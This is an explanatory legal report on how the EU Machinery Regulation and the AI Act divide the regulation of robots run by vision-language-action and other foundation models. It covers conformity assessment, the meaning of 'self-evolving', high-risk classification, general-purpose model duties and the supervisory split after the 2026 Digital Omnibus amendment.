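# How the EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation divide the governance of AI-driven robots

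## Robots run by foundation models and the EU's way of regulating products

Two European Union laws are relevant to a robot that runs on a large trained AI model. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety rules for machines and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems and on the general-purpose models behind many of them. Legislators wrote the two laws to work together, but in July 2026 they removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act. Whether both laws, only one or neither now covers such a robot depends on details of both texts, and those details are hard to understand without knowing how the robots work and how the EU regulates products.

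### From an instruction to a movement

Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so anyone can predict what they will do by reading the program. *Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the standard example of an arm in a shielded cell that makes the same weld at the same point and stops if the workpiece is out of place.

A robot foundation model has no such program to read. It is a large model, trained on broad data, that lets a robot carry out many tasks. The most relevant kind here is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. The model card (a developer's fact sheet) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the inputs as text, images and numerical data on the robot's body position, and the outputs as robot actions, also in numerical form.

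Models convert a sentence into those numbers in different ways. RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, treated each action as a token, the unit of text that a language model processes and generates, so a network that could complete a sentence could also generate the next movement. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, traces the development from RT-2 to NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which joins a vision-language module to a separate action generator that refines random numbers into a motion. In both designs, the robot runs the model repeatedly, with new images each time.

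Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a current example from Google DeepMind. Someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The vision-language-action model controls the robot's whole body, including the feet, whereas Google's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster.

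For longer jobs, Google adds a second model that plans. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and weather forecast, chooses the clothes, and issues steps such as packing the rain jacket. Before moving anything, the action model breaks each step into segments of a few seconds, sometimes into single motions like closing the gripper. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner in the 2026 system is adapted from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because that model has many uses outside robotics, the AI Act's separate duties for model providers become relevant.

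The 2025 model produced the movements for the watering can without an engineer having written them. It had learned from thousands of tasks that the Gemini Robotics Team recorded on three types of robot, together with text, images and video from the internet. Some of what it learned on one robot carried over to another, so the humanoid could perform tasks for which the team had collected data only on other robots. This flexibility also makes performance hard to predict. Google DeepMind tested its 2026 on-device model on two robots introduced only in the last stage of training. After the longest training shown in the model card, the success rates were 53.3% and 75.6%, up from 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version but still far below that of a welding arm.

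### What a manufacturer does before and after sale

EU product safety law suits the welding arm very well. The steps the arm's maker takes to comply show how the law works.

A manufacturer first finds out which laws apply and what they require. For a machine, the main requirements are the essential health and safety ones in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. These set binding goals but let the manufacturer choose how to meet them. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024), a law professor in Oslo, contrasts this "New Approach" with an older one in which lawmakers wrote the technical specifications into the law itself.

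The maker then assesses the risks, such as where the arm might crush a hand or what could happen when someone reaches in to free a jammed part. It designs out the dangers it can, guards against those it can't, and warns users about any that remain. Mahler notes that the assessment also covers psychological stress, so the maker of a hospital robot has to consider whether the robot is tall enough to frighten a patient.

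Makers turn to harmonised standards for details such as how strong a fence must be and how quickly an arm must stop. These are European technical standards. If a maker follows one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. A maker may take another route, but must then show in its own documents how the product complies. Standards can lag behind both the machines and the law. CMS reported at the end of June 2026 that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was out but not yet listed in the Official Journal, so following it gave no presumption of conformity.

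Someone then has to check the product against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, makers can do this themselves in some cases and in others need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. For machinery, the choice depends on a list of categories with a "serious inherent potential risk", which Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation subjects to stricter procedures. The strictest part of the list includes certain learning machines, and one ground for putting a category there is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology.

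If the machine passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer is responsible for this whole process, including the technical documentation. An ordinary machine does not need prior approval from a public authority. The manufacturer can then sell the machine throughout the EU, because member states may not block a compliant machine on safety grounds that the Regulation covers.

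National market surveillance authorities police products already on the market. Their work is governed by Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, one of three acts in the European Commission's outline of the general framework. The maker must keep its documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. If a machine turns out not to comply, the maker has to fix it, withdraw it or recall it. Authorities may also ask for source code or programming logic where they need it to check compliance. This is useful for checking a welding program, but less so for a trained network, because the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that no one can read as instructions.

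### A purpose fixed before sale

All of this assumes that the maker knows what the machine is for. Under Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, a machine must meet the essential requirements when it is properly installed and maintained and used for its intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. This is sensible, since no machine is safe for every use, but it means that the purpose must be settled first. The purpose determines which hazards the maker looks for, which standard fits, what a notified body tests and what the instructions for use permit. It is also part of the definition of machinery, which covers linked parts, at least one of them moving, joined together "for a specific application".

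It is hard to name the specific application of a humanoid that will fetch a watering can or pack a suitcase, depending on what it is told. The model's developer does not supply one. Google DeepMind offers its on-device model as a general base for a variety of tasks on two-armed robots and as a core component of other people's systems. The robot's maker therefore has to name the purpose, but may not know it either. Mahler points out that the user typically determines what a robot does and where, and that both change with the user's commands.

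A robot can carry a box of paper towels and a pan of hot oil with much the same grip and steps, but the hazard is different. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has failed to reason that the glass will fall, even though all its motors may be working properly. The paper concludes that current rules for robots are poorly suited to systems with high autonomy and continuous learning, because both properties disrupt the usual ways of testing for safety. The law firm CMS makes a similar point, that the law has relied on products being predictable and having a fixed function.

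Product law has long coped with versatile machines. Firms sell bare robot arms with no set application, and such an arm counts as "partly completed machinery" if it cannot do a specific job by itself and is only meant to be built into something larger. Whoever builds it into a working line gives it a purpose and assesses the result. A humanoid's maker could similarly define a narrow purpose, such as lifting closed boxes up to a certain weight, indoors, among trained staff, and have the software block other uses. "Reasonably foreseeable" conditions also include many that the maker never intended. Mahler sees no real obstacle in the definition of machinery, because robots will regularly meet it unless a listed exclusion applies.

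A harder problem arises when a worker tells a humanoid to do something it has never done before. Somebody assesses a welding line when engineers convert it to another product, but nobody assesses the humanoid's new task, and it is doubtful that the law requires anyone to. The Machinery Regulation does cover "substantial modification", but defines it as a physical or digital change to the machine that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures. The Commission's general handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), has a related test for when a changed product counts as new. As the law firm Cooley (2022) summarises it, the change must go beyond what was foreseen in the first risk assessment and must alter the hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then supply the product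 again or, under some laws, put it into service.

A spoken instruction changes neither the hardware nor the software, so on an ordinary reading it is not a modification of the robot, however dangerous the task. The law therefore relies almost entirely on the assessment before sale, which has to deal with tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The Machinery Regulation's special rules for learning machines partly address this problem.

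### How there came to be two laws

The Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until 20 January 2027. As a directive, it requires member states to pass national laws to a common pattern, whereas the Machinery Regulation that replaces it will apply directly. The Directive dates from a time when robots worked behind fences or in shielded cells. According to Mahler, it did not consider robots that share a space with people, but the Regulation does.

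In 2017 the European Parliament called for much broader legislation in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution centred on "smart robots", meaning physical, non-biological machines that have autonomy, adapt their behaviour to their surroundings and may also learn from experience. Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself, so it asked the Commission to propose one covering the legal questions that robotics and AI would foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The resolution's topics included liability, care robots and a new European agency for the field.

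The Commission set up expert groups on ethics and liability, but no single robotics law followed. Instead, in April 2021, it proposed the AI Act and a regulation to replace the Machinery Directive. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* records that earlier work had found a number of gaps in the directive. Mahler calls the machinery proposal a limited and conservative fulfilment of what Parliament had wanted. That seems fair, since the word "robot" has no legal function in it.

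The Machinery Regulation protects health and safety, chiefly of people but also, where appropriate, of domestic animals, property and the environment. The AI Act also protects health and safety, along with fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Writing in 2024, before the amendment, Mahler thought this difference need not cause much trouble, because the AI Act could apply wherever a robot threatened rights, for instance in police work.

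### A humanoid in a warehouse

This report tests both laws against one example, which is close to systems that already exist. In *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, the American company Figure describes using its own vision-language-action model, Helix, to handle packages. *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026) reports on a livestreamed demonstration in May 2026 in which Figure's humanoid robots sorted 22,000 packages over 17 hours. Figure staged the demonstration itself in a warehouse-style setting, so it is better evidence of the robots' endurance than of their safety around people.

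Suppose a manufacturer sells a humanoid robot to a warehouse. A worker tells it to move boxes from a pallet to a conveyor belt, and later to clear a blocked aisle. A vision-language-action model generates the robot's movements. A second, much smaller network, trained on images of people, monitors the area around the robot and stops it when someone comes close. Both networks finished training before the sale and do not continue learning in the warehouse.

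The separate detector reflects what developers advise. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* explains that Google DeepMind's robot models can detect people entering their work area and are designed to stop, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's on-device model card recommends layers of protection around the model, including hardware-specific safety mechanisms. The terms for its 2026 planning model prohibit users from using it in safety-critical applications. A cautious manufacturer might choose a laser scanner that involves no learning, but the example uses a trained detector because that choice raises the legal questions.

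The detector performs what the Machinery Regulation calls a safety function, because its only purpose is to reduce a danger to people and the danger grows if it fails. That idea is central to both the Regulation's rules for learning machines and the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. The vision-language-action model's job is to move boxes, but its output determines where a heavy metal arm goes next, and a bad movement can injure someone before the detector has stopped the robot.

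## The laws as adopted in 2023 and 2024

The warehouse humanoid is a single machine containing two trained networks, and the Machinery Regulation applies to all of it. Some requirements apply to any machine with a control system, and others apply because the robot walks autonomously among people. The Regulation also has special rules for learning machines. These matter most for the robot's software, but it is uncertain whether they apply to it.

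### What the Machinery Regulation requires of the robot

Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets general rules for control systems. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall or fly off. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

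These rules apply however the maker produced the software, so they cover the vision-language-action model as well as the person-detector. If the model drops a box on someone's foot, the maker can't argue in its defence that the model was never meant to protect anyone. However, under Annex III, if the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible. A maker whose model still drops some boxes is likely to rely on that clause.

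The humanoid also counts as autonomous mobile machinery, assuming it can perform its essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment may call for both. The humanoid's detector is meant to meet the detection requirement.

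Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine also needs a supervisory function, a remote link that gives a human supervisor information and alerts. The function may only let the supervisor stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the working area directly or indirectly. Nobody has to watch all the time, but the robot must not be able to operate when the function is off. Mahler points out that the Regulation doesn't specify when a person must be supervising or how a company should staff the job. It leaves both questions to standards, user instructions and other laws.

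Because people work near the robot, its maker must prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress. The maker must adapt the precautions to whether workers only share the space with the robot, such as when picking orders in the next aisle, or interact with it, such as when handing it boxes.

The most demanding rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside a "defined task and movement space". It must be possible at all times to correct the machines to keep them safe. Where relevant, they must respond appropriately to people, for instance through speech or gestures, and communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. Software-based safety systems must also allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded. The data must remain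 available for one year, solely so that the maker can prove compliance if an authority asks.

That last rule covers only the decisions of safety systems, so after an accident the humanoid's records would show when the detector registered the worker, but not necessarily why the vision-language-action model swung the arm. Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require a "black box" that stores sensor input and, if possible, the system's reasoning in the minutes before an accident.

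They also doubt that anyone can yet certify compliance with the task and movement limits. They argue that cars are easier to certify because they usually stay on roads. Laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms can't be expected to evaluate a robot that may go almost anywhere. The movement limits seem more manageable, since engineers can draw a boundary on a map and enforce it with ordinary software. Nobody has an equally simple way to limit the tasks of a robot that takes spoken instructions, and Mahler leaves this to future standards.

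Perlo and colleagues find the duty to allow correction "at all times" just as unclear. It could mean changing the robot's actions as it moves, sending it a new model over the air, or something else, and they ask who would do the monitoring. For a walking robot, the supervisory function partly answers this, but a supervisor who can only stop, start or park the robot corrects its behaviour only in a limited sense. In *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023) also note that a robot may treat a person's corrective intervention as noise unless it has the right parameters for interpreting human intentions. Without them, the humanoid might ignore a worker who pushes its arm aside.

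### Whether a model that has stopped learning is "self-evolving"

Both of the humanoid's networks finished learning before it was sold. If such networks do not count as self-evolving, the special rules on task limits, decision records, correction and communication do not apply to the humanoid. Its detector may also be exempt from examination by a notified body.

Two entries in Annex I, Part A, of the Machinery Regulation require that examination. Point 5 lists safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The Regulation counts something as a safety component only if a company sells it separately. Point 6 uses the same words for systems that are embedded in a machine and not sold separately, and it lists the machine "in respect only of those systems". A detector that the humanoid's maker trained for its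 own robot would fall under point 6, and one bought from a supplier under point 5. If the maker buys the detector, it does not need a second outside assessment just because it builds the detector into the robot.

The Regulation never defines "self-evolving". Its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help with interpretation but are not rules. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, so it fits the first half of that description, but it does not really fit the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour. Recital 54 lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons learning safety systems need an outside check. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

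The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", however, supports the opposite reading, that frozen systems are not covered, because a network with fixed parameters doesn't evolve. Annex III also requires makers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests change after the sale. The drafting history supports this reading too. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have listed all AI systems ensuring safety functions, which would clearly have included frozen ones, but the legislators chose the narrower-sounding phrase.

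Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues for the broad reading. It says the law covers what a system can do as a result of learning, whenever that learning took place, so even a reinforcement-learning system frozen before deployment would count. Intertek sells this kind of assessment and gains from a broad reading, but one of its points is still persuasive. The vast majority of machine-learning systems in use are frozen, so if they don't count, Part A covers very few products. It may cover fewer still because Annex III forbids a machine to change its own settings where this could create a hazard, which leaves little room for a safety function that keeps learning.

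The broad reading therefore seems somewhat better for safety functions, mainly because the two entries would cover very little under the narrow one. This is far from certain, so a cautious maker would have a notified body assess the detector.

Official guidance has not yet resolved the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running update from a seller of compliance software, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters of a new guide on 5 November 2026. These cover restraint systems, vibrations, overhead power lines and parts of the rules on control systems. By October, the editorial group had not fully approved its draft on AI-based safety functions and was still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. The guide will not be binding.

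### The AI Act's original test

The AI Act avoids this difficulty in its definition of an AI system. The definition, which Mahler quotes, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. The detector and the vision-language-action model are therefore both AI systems, whether or not they are frozen. They are not necessarily high-risk AI systems, which have to meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

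For products, Article 6(1) originally set two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed product laws, or be such a product itself. The product also had to require third-party conformity assessment. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May, two months before the amendment. The general part of the package, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

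The detector clearly meets the first condition, because one of the Commission's examples of a safety component is a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or lower speed to prevent injury. If a frozen network counts as self-evolving, the detector also meets the second condition through Part A and is therefore high-risk.

The vision-language-action model also meets the first condition, but under a different part of the Act's definition of a safety component. Moving boxes is automation, which the Commission doesn't regard as a safety function. However, the definition also includes a component whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, requires a safety component to be designed or intended for a safety function. For the Act's broader definition, the Commission gives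 the example of a system that targets farmland for chemical spraying. Its purpose may be to save chemicals, but it can endanger people if it fails to account for someone standing nearby. The model that moves the humanoid's arms seems to fit this part of the definition at least as clearly.

The model probably does not meet the second condition, even though it can break someone's arm. Point 6 lists the machine only in respect of its learning safety systems, and nothing else in Annex I covers a humanoid or the software that moves it. On the more natural reading, the notified body examines the detector, and the model is not high-risk. There is an argument for the opposite reading, because the test in Article 6(1) is whether the *product* needs outside assessment, and the product is the humanoid. The detector puts the humanoid on the Part A list, so one could say that the humanoid needs outside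 assessment and that every AI safety component in it is therefore high-risk.

Existing commentary supports this reading but does not quite confirm it. The European Commission treats AI safety components of products covered by Annex I to the Machinery Regulation as high-risk, which is consistent with either view. Mahler comes closer to confirming it by applying both laws to "the respective safety component or embedded system", such as a learning emergency stop, and separating this from other AI software that merely runs on a robot. His examples of such software are a migration-control tool, which may be high-risk because of its use, and workplace emotion recognition, which the AI Act bans. Both would have the same legal status if they ran on a laptop. The vision-language-action model fits neither group, because it performs no safety function but is what makes the robot physically dangerous.

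The outcome also depends on how the maker describes its product. A safety function must be part of the system's intended purpose, which the Commission looks for in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the maker dropped the separate detector and advertised that the vision-language-action model keeps the robot away from people, that model would have a safety function and, on the broad reading of "self-evolving", would need assessment by a notified body. Putting the protective task in a small separate network keeps the large model out of that assessment. This is also sound engineering, because a small detector is much easier to test. However, the large model gets less outside scrutiny even though it is less predictable.

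If frozen networks are not self-evolving, the detector's status depends on whether a supplier sells it separately or the robot's maker builds it in. Part B of Annex I, which has less strict procedures, lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". This entry seems to cover only detectors sold separately, because built-in parts are not safety components under the Machinery Regulation. Makers of Part B products may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission would still classify an AI system of this kind as high-risk because, in its view, the choice of procedure does not alter the risk. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, calls this the most operationally significant clarification in the draft.

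The Commission's view is also open to challenge, because someone who may lawfully do the assessment alone is not, in ordinary language, "required to undergo" one by a third party. The Commission relies on a recital in the 2025 toy safety law, which adopts its view for toys, and it extends that reasoning to machinery.

The gap in coverage for the vision-language-action model comes more from the machinery list than from the AI Act. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, each product law determines which products need outside assessment, so the Act's product test omits whatever the machinery list omits. The Commission can add categories to the list by delegated act, a binding rule that it adopts under a power in the Machinery Regulation and that Parliament or the Council may object to. Robots run by foundation models seem to be good candidates for Part A because the methods for assessing their risks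 are still uncertain.

### One detector under two laws

If the detector is high-risk, its maker would have had to meet both sets of requirements for the same part. Mahler found in 2024 that the two sets duplicate each other at least on human oversight and records. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it operates, and the Machinery Regulation requires that people can supervise and correct the machine. The details differ, but an engineer could probably satisfy both with much the same controls. The maker would have needed only one conformity assessment, because the AI Act adds its requirements to the machinery rules' assessment procedure.

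The AI Act requires automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions, kept for a year. A company that keeps everything for a year complies with both periods, so Perlo and colleagues go too far in calling the requirements contradictory. A more practical difficulty, according to Mahler, is that the two laws cover different data, and EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep data that identify workers. Neither law clearly requires a record of the vision-language-action model's own decisions, because the model is probably not high-risk under the AI Act and is not a safety system under the Machinery Regulation.

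Scholars disagree about whether a new law is needed. Vecellio Segate and Daly argue that it is, because a learning robot working beside people combines the unpredictability of machine learning with the usual risks of close contact, and the Machinery Regulation closes only some of the gaps in the older rules. They propose a binding EU regulation on occupational health and safety for such robots. Under it, the robots would even be built to enforce safety rules on themselves and the people around them.

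Mahler replies that their article, which he otherwise considers excellent, deals mainly with the old Machinery Directive because they submitted it before the Regulation was adopted. He is right that the Regulation contains more rules for such robots than they acknowledge, including those on contact, stress and communication. But he concedes part of their case. The Regulation governs the robot that the maker sells and contains little about how a warehouse then uses it, and it leaves member states free to set their own rules to protect workers who use machines. Mahler would fill such gaps step by step, after seeing how the two laws work in practice.

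That trial never took place, because the July 2026 amendment separated the two laws for machinery six months before the Machinery Regulation was due to apply. Vecellio Segate and Daly wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and the amendment has since superseded the double coverage that Mahler described and the tangled requirements that Perlo and colleagues complained about in 2025. The doubts about frozen models, task limits and correction concern the Machinery Regulation's own wording, and they matter more now that it is the main law governing AI-driven robots.

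## The rules for general-purpose models and the model inside a robot

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and these rules apply whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system from the models. They could therefore cover the humanoid's vision-language-action model even though that model is probably not high-risk.

### What a model's provider must do

The duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

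Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and to give authorities this documentation on request. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation is somewhat relevant to physical safety, because a robot maker needs to know a model's limits before it can assess the risks, but the copyright policy and the summary are not. Article 53 doesn't require the provider to find out whether the model could injure someone, or to make it safer.

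Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model that took less training but matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

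These extra duties concern physical harm, but mainly on a large scale. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and safety, but the harm must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A humanoid crushing one worker's hand doesn't meet that description, but a fault in a model that runs thousands of robots might, especially if a single update delivered it to all of them.

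### The test for a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The Act doesn't specify how wide the range must be, but Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data instead of labels that people added.

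The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. It chose language because, in its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

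The test is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech passes the test, yet it is not general-purpose because its tasks are too narrow. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The 2025 guidelines still seem to be current. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, refers readers to them, and the July 2026 amendment did not change the definition.

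### Three kinds of robot model

**A language model that plans.** Google DeepMind's 2026 planner, which the company adapted from Gemini 3.5 Flash, is easy to classify as a general-purpose model. It generates language, and if a billion-parameter model typically needs about 10²³ operations to train, a commercial model like this almost certainly exceeds the threshold. Adapting it for robots does not create a new model, because the European Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. Google therefore has to keep the original documentation up to date as it trains the model for robots.

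How the rules treat a vision-language-action model fine-tuned from a language model depends on who does the fine-tuning, meaning the further training on robot data. If a company fine-tunes its own general-purpose model, the lifecycle rule suggests that the result is still the same general-purpose model, even if the version inside the robot only outputs movements. None of the Commission's examples deals with this odd result. The company could argue that the version it sells no longer performs a wide enough range of tasks to count as general-purpose.

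A robot maker that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so if the model stays the same size, the maker would need more than a third as much data as the original developer used. Few makers are likely to have that much robot data, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

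A maker that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure has to use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example above, if the original model has no systemic risk, the substitute is about one-thirtieth of the real threshold, so a maker whose supplier keeps the figure secret could become a provider much sooner.

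Below the threshold, the original developer documents the language model. The model rules do not require the robot maker to document the training that taught the robot to move, although that training matters most for physical safety. Above the threshold, the maker's duties under these rules cover only its own modification. Whoever sells the finished robot must still prepare the technical documentation that the Machinery Regulation requires.

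It is also somewhat unclear whether a fine-tuned model can still "generate language". Gemini Robotics 1.5 can, because it reasons in ordinary language between movements. Other models contain a language model but send the robot only movement commands. The test is what a model can do, so the ability to generate language should count even if the robot never uses it.

**A model trained only to output movements** fails the language part of the test and may fail the computation part too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with three billion parameters would have to process about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ operations.

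The closest examples in the guidelines are models trained only to play chess or video games, or to model physical systems. The Commission regards them as outside the rules even when they are trained with 10²⁴ operations, as long as their tasks are narrow. A model that can fold towels, sort parcels and open doors more plausibly performs a wide range of tasks than a chess program does. But one could also count these as a single task, moving things, much as the Commission does with sharpening any image. A model that only controls movement is probably not general-purpose today, though a very versatile one might fall under the exception.

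### Whether the argument about ESM3 applies to robots

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) object to the language test. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest, and it can do many protein tasks with little retraining. But it doesn't use human language, so under the guidelines it is not general-purpose. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, so the Act doesn't require its provider to assess whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

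The paper proposes that the Commission designate ESM3 anyway, or revise the guidelines to cover models that are general within one field. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.

The paper's figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest ESM3 model looks wrong. The paper says this model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, for which the rule of thumb above gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If so, the language test alone may exclude the largest ESM3, but the smallest, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would probably fail the computation test as well.

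Their point about generality does apply to robots. A movement-only model that handles hundreds of household and warehouse tasks is general within its field, as ESM3 is, and a revised test like the one they propose would probably cover it. The revised test would matter less for robot models built on language models, since many of those already pass the existing one.

The argument about systemic risk is weaker for robots than for ESM3. For ESM3, the paper can cite Annex XIII of the Act, which lists biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and Recital 110, which mentions weapons development. Recital 110 also mentions a model's capacity to control physical systems, but robots mostly endanger the people near them, a few at a time. If the model rules don't apply, a robot is still subject to the Machinery Regulation, whereas ESM3 is only software. The robot's maker would,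 however, lose a legal right to information about the model.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the robot

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities supervise machines and most AI systems. This divides responsibility even when one company makes both the robot and the model inside it, as Figure does with Helix.

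The Act originally allowed more overlap. Under its 2024 wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the AI Office could also supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model, with no exception for products. If Helix is a general-purpose model, the AI Office could therefore have supervised the AI system in Figure's robot.

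In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that rule. It gave the AI Office exclusive competence over such systems, including when the model and system come from different companies in the same group. But it excluded AI systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the Machinery Regulation. The AI Office would therefore supervise Helix, if it is general-purpose, while national authorities would supervise the robot.

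This division makes sense because national machinery inspectors know far more about crushing hazards and emergency stops than the AI Office does. But neither supervisor is responsible for the whole robot. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents complicate the division of responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities and could delay intervention. They are writing about agents in general, but the problem is at least as serious for robots. After an accident, the inspector can examine the humanoid, but the model's developer may hold much of the evidence about why the robot moved as it did.

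Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model may ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure covers only investigations of high-risk AI systems, and the humanoid's vision-language-action model is probably not one. Even if it were, the procedure would not apply, because the amended Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, including Article 75.

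A national authority under the AI Act that needs a general-purpose model's documentation for its supervisory tasks can ask the AI Office to request it. A machinery inspector can ask the robot's maker for the documentation, but the maker can provide only what it has.

### What a robot maker can demand from its supplier

If the humanoid's maker buys its vision-language-action model from another company and the model is general-purpose, Article 53(1)(b) entitles the maker to information about the model's capabilities and limitations. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is for, the types of system it can go into and how it interacts with outside hardware. The supplier may protect its trade secrets, and this provision doesn't require it to let the maker test the model or to help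 adapt it to a particular robot.

The information must also be intended to help the maker comply with "this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, but the humanoid's maker mostly needs it to comply with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page says more broadly that companies need the information for their duties under "this or other regulations". That supports reading the purpose to include other laws, but only as an aid to interpretation. In practice the difference may be small, because the same description of a model's limits is useful under both laws.

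Article 25(4) goes further and requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This applies to suppliers of all kinds of components, not just general-purpose models. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reads the original wording as already covering models. The Digital Omnibus now expressly includes AI models and makes breaches punishable by fines.

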